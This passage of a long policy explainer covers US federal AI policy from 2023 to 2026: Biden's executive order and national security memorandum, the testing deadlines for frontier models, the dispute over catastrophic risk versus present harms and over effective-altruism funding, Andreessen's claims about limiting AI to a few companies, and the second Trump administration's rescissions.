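Biden's order had also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which he issued on 24 October 2024. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the nearly 40-page document as the most comprehensive statement so far of American policy on AI and national security. Much of it concerns subjects other than frontier AI risk, such as attracting foreign talent, building data centres and getting the military and spy agencies to use AI faster. It also has a classified annex, which officials told reporters was mainly about threats from adversaries, according to SpaceDaily.

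The memorandum uses performance rather than a compute threshold to decide which models to test. The full text, in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition avoids several of the problems with a compute threshold but is vaguer, which matters less when testing is voluntary.

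Biden made AISI the main point of contact between the government and AI developers for testing before and after release. AISI would lead the unclassified tests, except on nuclear risk, while other agencies built classified ones. The table shows how the White House text divided the work, with each deadline converted from days into a date.

| Risk | Who was responsible | What they had to do | Deadline |
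|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous behaviour (unclassified) | AISI | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| Cyber (classified) | National Security Agency, through its AI Security Center | Build the capacity for rapid, systematic tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Seek to build the capacity for rapid, systematic tests | 21 February 2025 |
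| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological (classified) | Energy Department, Homeland Security Department and AISI | Write a roadmap for future tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Chemical and biological (classified) | Energy Department | Set up a pilot project able to run tests | 21 July 2025 |

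The split follows which agencies already held the secret information. A serious test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to compare its answers with information that is secret by law, which the Energy Department manages. Classified biological testing was further behind, partly because the tests could cause diplomatic problems if they were mistaken for work on offensive weapons. The roadmap had to include safeguards to prevent that misunderstanding.

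AISI's unclassified tests were to cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. No agency was assigned a matching classified programme, probably because none had long experience in this area.

Other agencies had to share their test results with AISI within 30 days. If any of them decided that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would normally tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, though the developer didn't have to follow the recommendations. AISI also had until 22 April 2025 to publish guidance on how companies should test and manage their own models, and until 21 July to send the president its first annual report on the test results.

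### Limits on the government's own use of AI

Trump's 2020 principles for government AI had exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that covered them. In the text that AGORA reproduces, agencies may not use AI in national security systems to:

- remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons
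- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum.

The nuclear rule deals most directly with catastrophe. It covers the steps that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out, so it would also bar an unsupervised AI system from telling the president that an attack was under way.

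The framework allows other "high-impact" uses with extra precautions. These uses include malicious software that can rewrite itself, spread on its own or damage critical infrastructure, and AI that helps design or test dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear materials. From late April 2025, an agency would have to assess the risks of such a system, test it in realistic conditions and keep a human accountable for what it did. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits clearly outweighed the risks.

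An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions for up to a year at a time, including when they interfered with critical operations, but could not waive the bans on certain uses. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, and the larger departments had to publish a yearly count of waivers. A separate Defense Department directive continued to govern autonomous weapons.

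Critics worried more about surveillance and discrimination than about AI escaping human control. In a letter quoted by SpaceDaily, some warned that using AI in national security "risks perpetuating racial, ethnic or religious prejudice".

### What had agencies finished by January 2025?

The executive order was in force for almost 15 months, and agencies did most of the early work on time. On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing large models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days. These included a draft of the rule for cloud companies and risk assessments of AI in every critical infrastructure sector.

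Companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). By then AISI had staff and a consortium of about 280 members, and it had completed one pre-release test of a model. NIST and AISI had also published voluntary guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models.

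It is hard to tell how much the government learned from the reports. The Defense Production Act keeps them confidential, so the public does not know which companies reported or what they said. Heim and Koessler found that no model had officially passed 10^26 operations, but companies could still have had something to report because the duty also covered plans and clusters.

The survey was also a weak basis for the ongoing duty Biden wanted, because it went only to companies the Commerce Department already knew about. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent replacement, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have required each developer to come forward.

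Under the proposed rule, any American company, organisation or individual above the thresholds would email the department every quarter with its plans for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover training planned up to 15 October. The department would then send questions about training, weights, red-teaming and other safety matters, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. After reporting any activity, a developer would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

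The department kept the general threshold at 10^26 operations and planned a separate survey for biology models. It proposed raising the connection speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Spreading a cluster across several buildings would therefore no longer exempt a company from reporting if the links between them were fast enough.

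The burden would have been light. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. Companies that ignored the rule could face civil and criminal penalties, according to *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* by the law firm Hinckley Allen. The firm expected a final version within months. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, but when Biden left office the department had not issued a final rule, and the cloud rule was also still a draft.

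The Biden administration had much less time to carry out the memorandum. Trump took office 88 days after Biden issued it, before any of the testing deadlines in the table. Even the 90-day deadlines, such as the one for a review of intelligence priorities, fell two days into the new administration. JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* gives 22 April 2025 as the deadline for AISI's guidance to developers, so Trump's appointees would decide whether to publish it.

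Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Later that week, he ordered his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025).

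## Did Biden's officials agree on catastrophic risk versus present harms?

Biden's officials mostly agreed that the government should act on both catastrophic risk and the harm AI was already doing. They disagreed about which deserved more attention, and at least one later completely dismissed the fear of losing control of AI. The argument became more bitter once reporters asked who had paid for the experts who emphasized catastrophic risk.

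### Harris widens the word "existential"

On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. She was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit, which was mainly about catastrophic risk. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) starts with that subject. She described cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of people, and said these threats "demand global action". She did not mention loss of control.

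She then argued that many smaller harms also feel existential to the people they affect. Her examples were a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also asked whether it is existential for democracy if people can no longer tell fact from fiction. She said AI safety should therefore cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

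Harris used "existential" in a new sense, applying it to anything that could ruin one person's life. People who study catastrophic risk use the word for threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin civilisation. Harris's usage does not help an official choose between testing a model for bioweapons knowledge and auditing a benefits algorithm, since both now count as safety.

She did not have to choose between catastrophic risk and present harms that day, though. She announced both AISI and draft rules for agencies' own use of AI. She also said ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights, transparency and preventing discrimination.

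The broad definition made Biden's safety standards easier to attack politically. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, quoted it in a letter to the think tank RAND as evidence that the standards were really a plan to control speech. People who only wanted bioweapons tests now had to defend them against a complaint about misinformation policy.

### The case for present harms

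Alondra Nelson led the White House science office when it developed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She had left government by October 2023, when she stressed AI's present harms at a Senate forum six days before Biden signed the order. In her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (Nelson, 2023), she told senators that AI had already put parents in jail wrongly, denied people mortgages, displaced workers and spread libel. She said these harms might get worse, but "we know they're already affecting us today".

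Part of Nelson's argument is that officials can count wrongful arrests and measure how often a lending algorithm errs, so they can find out whether a rule has helped, but they can't do this with an extinction. In an interview for BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2025* (2025), she said that we already know quite a lot about present dangers. She described the danger of a general AI turning against humans as "an industry talking point".

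She also thinks the companies have a motive to promote the belief that the technology is smarter than people. In her view, a public that believes this will feel too confused to rein the technology in, and many of those promoting the belief stand to profit from unrestricted development. In *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), she said she hoped the public would reject the idea that only people with a doctorate in computer science can have a say.

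The point about evidence seems much stronger to me than the point about motive would be on its own terms.

A company that wants to avoid regulation takes a risk when it tells the government that its product might kill everyone. The warning could also be true even if the company profits from people believing it.

One of the seven points of consensus Nelson offered the Senate was that AI should work for national security. She mostly disputed concerns about loss of control, rather than concerns about weapons or cyberattacks.

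### The case for preparing early

The national security staff argued less in public. Their best-known spokesman is Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI. Klein (2025) interviewed him for *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* soon after he left office. Buchanan stressed that the government had to be ready for general AI, which Klein says in his introduction is only a couple of years away. The two men discussed lost jobs as well as national security, so Buchanan's concerns overlapped with Nelson's.

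The case for readiness is that officials have to start preparing before anyone has been harmed. A court can compensate someone whom an algorithm wrongly denied a mortgage, and a regulator can then fix the algorithm, but nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophic pandemic. Hiring staff with security clearances and building classified tests also takes months.

The case for spending on catastrophic risk also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that AI would help someone kill 10 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, which would justify a lot of spending. If the chance were 1 in a million, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year. Nobody in 2023 could say with confidence which probability was closer to the truth, and people who distrusted the forecasters had little reason to accept the higher one.

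Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, declined to rank the two concerns. In July 2023, at the Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, she listed four kinds of risk: to truth and democracy, to safety and security, to privacy and civil rights, and to jobs. She also said that nobody yet had the tools to know whether a model was safe and effective, a gap that hampers work on bias as much as on bioweapons. She later told *Wired*, in an interview reproduced by Ben's Bites, that the executive order was deliberately broad because the risks would affect different people over different timelines.

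### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND researchers had played a key part in writing the order. The story mattered because of RAND's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe.

According to Cruz's letter, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped draft it. Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott had worked together in the Biden White House before moving to RAND. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* puts RAND's 2023 funding from Open Philanthropy at more than $15 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) lists a later gift of $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

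The size of RAND's role is less certain. Politico reported that Alstott and others supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting requirement for large models. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony to Congress on 19 September 2023 appear in the order. This overlap could mean that RAND wrote section 4, or that Alstott was recommending ideas the White House had already adopted.

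Cruz then inferred that RAND was serving AI companies that would benefit from the order. His evidence is weak. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm of these AI companies", but its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, though Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic. Cruz also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, though VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023.

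RAND told Fox News in 2025 that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological and emerging threats, told VentureBeat that the Politico article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He said his centre had no direct involvement, and that the rules on securing model weights came from the companies' voluntary commitments, which were made months before RAND's report on the subject.

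Nevo is right about the weights, and the July commitments covered red-teaming too. RAND may well have written much of section 4, but the White House had settled on most of the section's subjects by the summer.

### Fellows and borrowed academics

Cruz also objected to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places staff who work on AI in federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, and Matheny sat on its board. In other letters that year, Cruz argued that outside fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

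Buchanan's is the best-documented individual case, though he was an academic on loan rather than a Horizon fellow. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026) show that Matheny brought him into the White House from a Georgetown University centre. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month.

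Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same hiring law to recruit AI experts. The Examiner accepts that such ties don't show that donors dictate anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

A foundation that pays for most of the training in a small field still has influence, because it will affect who is available when the government needs experts quickly. Nevo made a similar point, saying that until recently effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them.

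Outside money also reached the side focused on present harms. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, relayed an earlier Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. That office published the Blueprint later in 2022.

### The fight over an appointment

In March 2024 the dispute reached NIST, AISI's parent agency. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They feared his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said managers had rushed the hiring.

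VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. It published before hearing back from Christiano, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo or AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly. The only named expert in the article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the weapons-risk work Biden had assigned. Kaushik also sympathised with the staff, because NIST was used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models".

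Raimondo appointed Christiano in April. The announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, credits him with pioneering work on training models from human feedback and with starting a leading programme of outside tests for frontier models. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the official defence that the new leaders were "the best in their fields".

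Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff who were considering leaving and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so it remained unclear whether anyone had resigned. Some unease at NIST is quite plausible, but there is little evidence of a revolt.

In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee made a better-founded complaint about how NIST was working. They criticised it for a lack of transparency about AISI and for planning research grants, possibly including one to RAND, without announcing a competition.

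### How the texts divided the work

The split is visible in the order, which puts most of its measures on catastrophic risk in section 4 and devotes several other sections to present harms.

| Part of the order | Main contents | Concern it mostly served |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4 | Reports on the largest models, red-teaming guidance, screening of DNA orders, infrastructure risks; also labels for AI-made content | Catastrophic risk |
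| Section 6 | Job loss and working conditions | Present harms |
| Section 7 | Discrimination in criminal justice, benefits, hiring and housing | Present harms |
| Section 8 | Protection of patients, consumers and students | Present harms |
| Section 9 | Privacy | Present harms |
| Section 10 | Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | Mostly present harms |

The White House budget office issued the guidance under section 10 as a draft in November 2023 and in final form in March 2024. The guidance divided risky uses into "rights-impacting" ones, such as screening job applicants, and "safety-impacting" ones, such as controlling a power grid. Agencies had to assess and test both kinds. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to look for discrimination and give people a way to appeal to a human. An agency that could not comply by 1 December 2024 generally had to stop using the system.

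These rules draw heavily on the Blueprint. Even the safety category has little to do with frontier models, because it depends on what an agency uses a system for. A small, old model used to run a dam would qualify. The guidance also exempted national security systems, which Biden dealt with separately in 2024.

### Did the two aims compete?

Efforts to address catastrophic risk and present harms competed little for legal authority. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for the reporting duty, would have been a poor basis for demanding reports on biased hiring software. Addressing present harms also required fewer new powers because, as Prabhakar told *Wired*, fraud was already illegal and existing laws banned discrimination in employment and lending. The only new compulsory duty on AI developers therefore addressed catastrophic risk, and the detailed rules on rights applied to the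 government itself.

There is also little sign that the two causes competed for money. Congress provided up to $10 million to set up AISI, less than Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023. Cutting that sum would have done very little for civil rights enforcement. Both causes relied on private donors, who mostly funded one or the other.

Staffing was more of a constraint, above all at NIST, a small agency that had to both write general guidance on AI risk and build a testing programme for weapons and cyber risks. Prabhakar's office also struggled to recruit. It did not fill the post of national chief technology officer during the period she described, largely because candidates from the industry had financial entanglements. This helps explain why the White House borrowed academics.

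The events of 2023 count against the claim that talk of extinction would crowd out attention to present harms. Five months after the extinction statement, Biden signed an order with several sections on present harms. Harris used her trip to a summit on catastrophic risk to announce rules against biased government AI.

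## Did Biden officials plan to limit AI to a few companies?

Biden officials probably did not plan to limit AI to a few companies, although some expected that only a few could afford the largest models. The claim that they planned it comes from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They say White House officials told them privately in 2024 that the government would closely control AI and that two or three large companies would survive. They also say officials told them not to fund start-ups and threatened to classify areas of mathematics as the government had once classified areas of physics.

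### What Andreessen and Horowitz said

The two men have told the story at least five times:

- 16 July 2024, on their own podcast. Andreessen said the White House had told them, "verbatim", that it had once made whole areas of physics secret and could do the same for AI: "we will classify any area of math" that seemed to be "leading in a bad direction". Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported the remark the next day.
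- 26 November 2024, on Joe Rogan's podcast. Andreessen described alarming meetings that spring at which officials told them "don't even start startups". Two or three companies would be left, under "full government control", according to the exchange as Inside Analysis transcribed it.
- December 2024, on Bari Weiss's podcast. In this version, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), officials said AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". TechCrunch (2024) quotes him as saying they told him "flat out" not to fund AI start-ups.
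- January 2025, in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. Andreessen dated the trip to May 2024 and said he had met "very senior people in the White House". He now described the plan as Biden's agenda for a second term.
- 13 February 2026, in AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz recalled telling an official that restricting AI models meant outlawing some mathematics. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

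Horowitz supports Andreessen's account of the nuclear comparison, so an official probably said something like it. But in Horowitz's version the official says only that the government could restrict mathematics, while in Andreessen's the official says that it will. An official who had just been told that regulating AI means outlawing mathematics might have mentioned nuclear secrecy simply to win the argument.

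The claim about start-ups changed more. On a podcast in July 2024, Andreessen gave his own view that Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI". He asked whether the officials were ignorant or were building a cartel deliberately, which would be an odd question if they had told him in May that they would allow only two or three companies. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Horowitz complaining on the same podcast that the White House thought start-ups would not be important and "only a few companies will be able to field big models". Horowitz was describing a forecast, but by November Andreessen was saying that officials planned to limit AI to a few companies.

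He also changed his emphasis when explaining why he backed Trump. In July he called Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw" and gave AI as a further reason. In November, when Rogan asked what he did after leaving such a meeting, he answered, "You endorse Donald Trump", according to Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024).

Andreessen didn't necessarily invent the meetings. He may have sharpened the story as he retold it, as people often do, especially to a sympathetic host. He also had reasons to interpret the officials uncharitably. His firm had invested in xAI, Mistral AI and Character.AI, and TechCrunch notes that he had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, almost a year before the trip.

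### What other people say

On the July podcast, the two investors named Jeff Zients, the chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, among the officials they had met. They did not say which of these officials, if any, had made the remarks.

In March 2025, Klein played Andreessen's account of the May trip to Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI. Buchanan said that he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had talked about start-ups and competitiveness. When Klein asked whether the account matched Buchanan's conversation with Andreessen, he didn't say yes or no, but pointed to the administration's record on competition. He said scaling laws would push the industry towards big companies, but that the administration had resisted this in many respects.

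This is not a denial. It is unclear whether Buchanan was at the meeting Andreessen described, and he could not speak for colleagues who had met Andreessen without him. But his remark about scaling laws suggests how the misunderstanding might have arisen. An official who said that only a few companies could stay at the frontier would have sounded threatening to an investor in their smaller competitors.

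Klein offered another explanation. He thought Andreessen was arguing against a view, held by some people who worry about AI safety, that the government will eventually have to regulate the most powerful models and stop their weights from circulating freely. Klein said he had not necessarily heard this view from the Biden administration.

Sam Altman of OpenAI was blunter, telling Weiss in December 2024, "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said he and other companies had met with the administration, and nobody had ever proposed such an arrangement. He has an interest in denying it, because OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies. But he also criticized Biden's staff, saying he doubted they were competent enough to carry out such a scheme.

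Two investors therefore still say that an official told them not to fund AI start-ups, and Altman, who was not there, disputes it. The administration's actions on start-ups and open models are much easier to check. The documents cannot rule out a secret plan for a second term, but several came out after May 2024 and should show which way officials were leaning.

### The July 2024 report on open-weight models

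A government that wanted only two or three AI companies would probably have started by restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most start-ups can't afford to train a large model, so many adapt an open-weight one. Without open weights, they would have to rent access from the large developers.

Biden's officials had a serious reason to consider restrictions. As Buchanan told Klein, users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, including those that make it refuse to help with a biological weapon. The developer also can't recall the model once people have copied it.

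The 2023 executive order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, to study open models, whose weights anyone can download. On 30 July 2024, two months after the trip Andreessen described, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government not restrict the weights of models then available. It favoured open models partly because they make AI available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

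NTIA wanted the government to monitor the risks instead:

- Collect evidence, by researching the safety of powerful models and tracking indicators of particular risks.
- Evaluate it, by setting thresholds at which an indicator would signal that policy might need to change.
- Act if necessary, by restricting access to models or in some other way, such as limiting access to the physical materials someone would need for a biological attack.

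Andreessen could fairly point to the last step, because NTIA recommended keeping the option to restrict "certain classes of model weights in the future" and conceded that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. This might have unsettled a start-up founder planning several years ahead. But if officials had already decided to close down the open ecosystem, they would have had little reason to publish a case for leaving it alone.

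### How much did the 2023 order burden small companies?

The executive order's main requirement, reporting to the government, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training a model at that threshold would cost roughly $450 million, far beyond the typical start-up's budget. This estimate assumes that a company rents Nvidia A100 chips for $2 an hour each and gets 40% of their theoretical speed, or about 125 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, the training run would take around 220 million chip-hours.

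A company with that much to spend can easily afford the paperwork. Buchanan told Klein that some chief executives estimated that sharing their safety results would take one employee a day. The Commerce Department's estimate for its proposed permanent rule was higher, and works out to about 330 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. Eight weeks' pay is still very little compared with the cost of training the model.

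The order put a greater burden on small biology companies. Its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, so on the same assumptions a reportable model would cost about $450,000 to train. A small biotechnology start-up could afford that, and would then have had to report to the government like a large laboratory.

Other parts of the order were meant to help smaller companies. Section 5 encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to use its powers to protect competition in AI and told agencies to give small developers technical help and access to resources. Buchanan also cited White House guidance that encouraged agencies to buy AI from a wide range of vendors.

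He denies that the large laboratories asked for the reporting duty to protect themselves, saying they didn't know it was coming and "weren't all thrilled" when it did. The duty did build on promises that the White House had drafted with the companies, so they had more influence than his account suggests. But 16 companies eventually signed those promises, including Cohere and Stability AI, so the promises were probably not meant to limit the industry to two or three.

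The investors had a better argument about where the rules might lead. A reporting duty can become a licensing system, and a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more revenue. These are good reasons for a start-up investor to oppose the order, but they don't show that anyone in the White House wanted to eliminate start-ups.

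### The January 2025 export rule

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created the first American export controls on model weights. Companies would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies.

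The department exempted every model with published weights, however much computing power had gone into it. It judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open release could have exempted more closed models.

This is probably the best evidence against Andreessen's account. After losing the election, the officials used their last chance to restrict weights only on those of the most advanced closed models. The restriction would have burdened companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which the plan supposedly favored, while start-ups could have kept building on published models.

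The rule's chip controls fit the claim somewhat better. They capped how much computing power most countries could import and offered approved companies an easier way to build data centres abroad, on conditions that mainly suited the largest American cloud providers. That could have made the industry more concentrated, although the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from China and keep most of the computing in the United States and allied countries.

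The controls on weights never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

### Could the government classify mathematics?

The threat Andreessen reported would have been very difficult to carry out. The government can keep nuclear weapons research secret because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers such information even when a private person comes up with it. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI.

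Under the ordinary classification rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they cannot classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. A president could rewrite these rules, but could not take control of undergraduate mathematics by executive order. The comparison with Cold War nuclear physics is also exaggerated, since nuclear physicists kept publishing throughout that period while weapons design stayed secret.

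Horowitz gave another reason to doubt that such a policy would work. He told AWG that the Soviet Union had obtained the design of the atomic bomb despite the secrecy around it.

### From endorsement to official history

Andreessen and Horowitz first made the claim while endorsing Trump, so it was politically useful from the start. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to political groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. On the July podcast, the two men read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order and said they had confirmed it with Trump over dinner.

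Techdirt suggests that Trump rewrote part of his platform after talking to them. This is doubtful, at least for the promise to repeal the order, because Trump had already said in December 2023 that he would cancel it, months before the meetings that alarmed Andreessen.

In July 2025 Trump accused Biden of wanting to limit AI to a few large companies. His accusation went further than Andreessen's, which had blamed senior staff. Andreessen had also complained that he could not get a meeting with Biden.

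The story returned in early 2026, during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over military use of the company's models. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Two days later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Andreessen's account "True", according to MRC Free Speech America. Some conservatives now treated Anthropic as one of the companies Biden had meant to favour. In April the Washington Examiner used its documents on Buchanan's hiring to link Biden's AI policy to Anthropic, but the documents do not show that anyone planned to shut out the company's competitors.

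By then Andreessen Horowitz had plenty of influence of its own. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that senior White House officials regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government when considering moves that could affect AI companies. Common Dreams reported that the firm and its founders have put $115 million into the 2026 midterm elections.

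In mid-2026 the Trump administration began restricting model releases itself. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to both investors, argued that this was worse than what they had accused Biden of planning. It found no public sign that either regretted supporting Trump. It concluded that they had wanted access all along, and quoted the investor Jason Calacanis, who said Silicon Valley was upset "because Biden didn't return their calls". Access may well have mattered to them, but by their own account they had already met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary.

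## What did the second Trump administration drop and keep in 2025?

On his first day back in office, Trump dropped the reporting requirement, the federal government's only mandatory rule for frontier developers. His administration kept the voluntary testing of frontier models, but renamed the institute that did it, shortened its list of risks and gave it more work on foreign models. In December 2025 Trump also moved against state AI laws, which by then were the main source of binding rules on catastrophic risk.

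### What ended in January

Biden's executive order was one of 78 actions that Trump revoked together on 20 January 2025. In the revocation, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but gave no reason related to AI.

Companies no longer had to report their large training runs, clusters or test results. The order behind the Commerce Department's draft rules on quarterly reports and foreign cloud customers was no longer in force, and the department finalised neither rule that year. Trump did not change the Defense Production Act itself, so a president could impose a similar reporting requirement as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

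FedScoop reports that Trump told two senior advisers to rescind, replace or amend "as appropriate" the work agencies had already done under the revoked order, since revoking it did not undo that work. He gave a similar instruction three days later in an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that Trump told officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI, which is too strong because several of them survived 2025.

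| Biden-era measure | What happened to it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large models and clusters | Trump revoked it on 20 January |
| Draft rules on reporting and cloud customers | They lapsed without final versions |
| Export controls on closed model weights | The Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind them |
| Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | The White House budget office replaced it in April |
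| AISI | The commerce secretary renamed it CAISI in June and changed its mandate |
| Voluntary testing of companies' models | It continued |
| The companies' 2023 commitments | They stayed in place |
| NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk | It stayed in place, but the White House asked for edits |
| The 2024 national security memorandum | It stayed in force until June 2026 |

### Why the memorandum lasted longer

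Trump also told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. That deadline passed on 6 March 2025, and the AI memorandum stayed in force for another 15 months. LawAI, a legal research institute, had seen this as a real possibility, noting after the 2024 election that national security policy tends to change less than other policy when a new president arrives.

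Biden's deadlines for testing frontier models therefore fell while his instructions still applied. This does not prove that agencies followed the instructions, and much of the testing was classified.

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused the old memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single vendors, neither of which concerns tests for weapons risks.

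In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who had worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change". Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, stressed a change in frontier-model testing. Biden had sent it through a civilian standards body, while Trump was bringing it in-house and making it a term of government contracts.

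Nguyen's point matters more for catastrophic risk. The new memorandum does not mention CAISI, and most of the testing it describes is meant to check whether military and intelligence systems are secure and reliable. A model could pass those tests and still help an amateur make a pathogen.

### From AISI to CAISI

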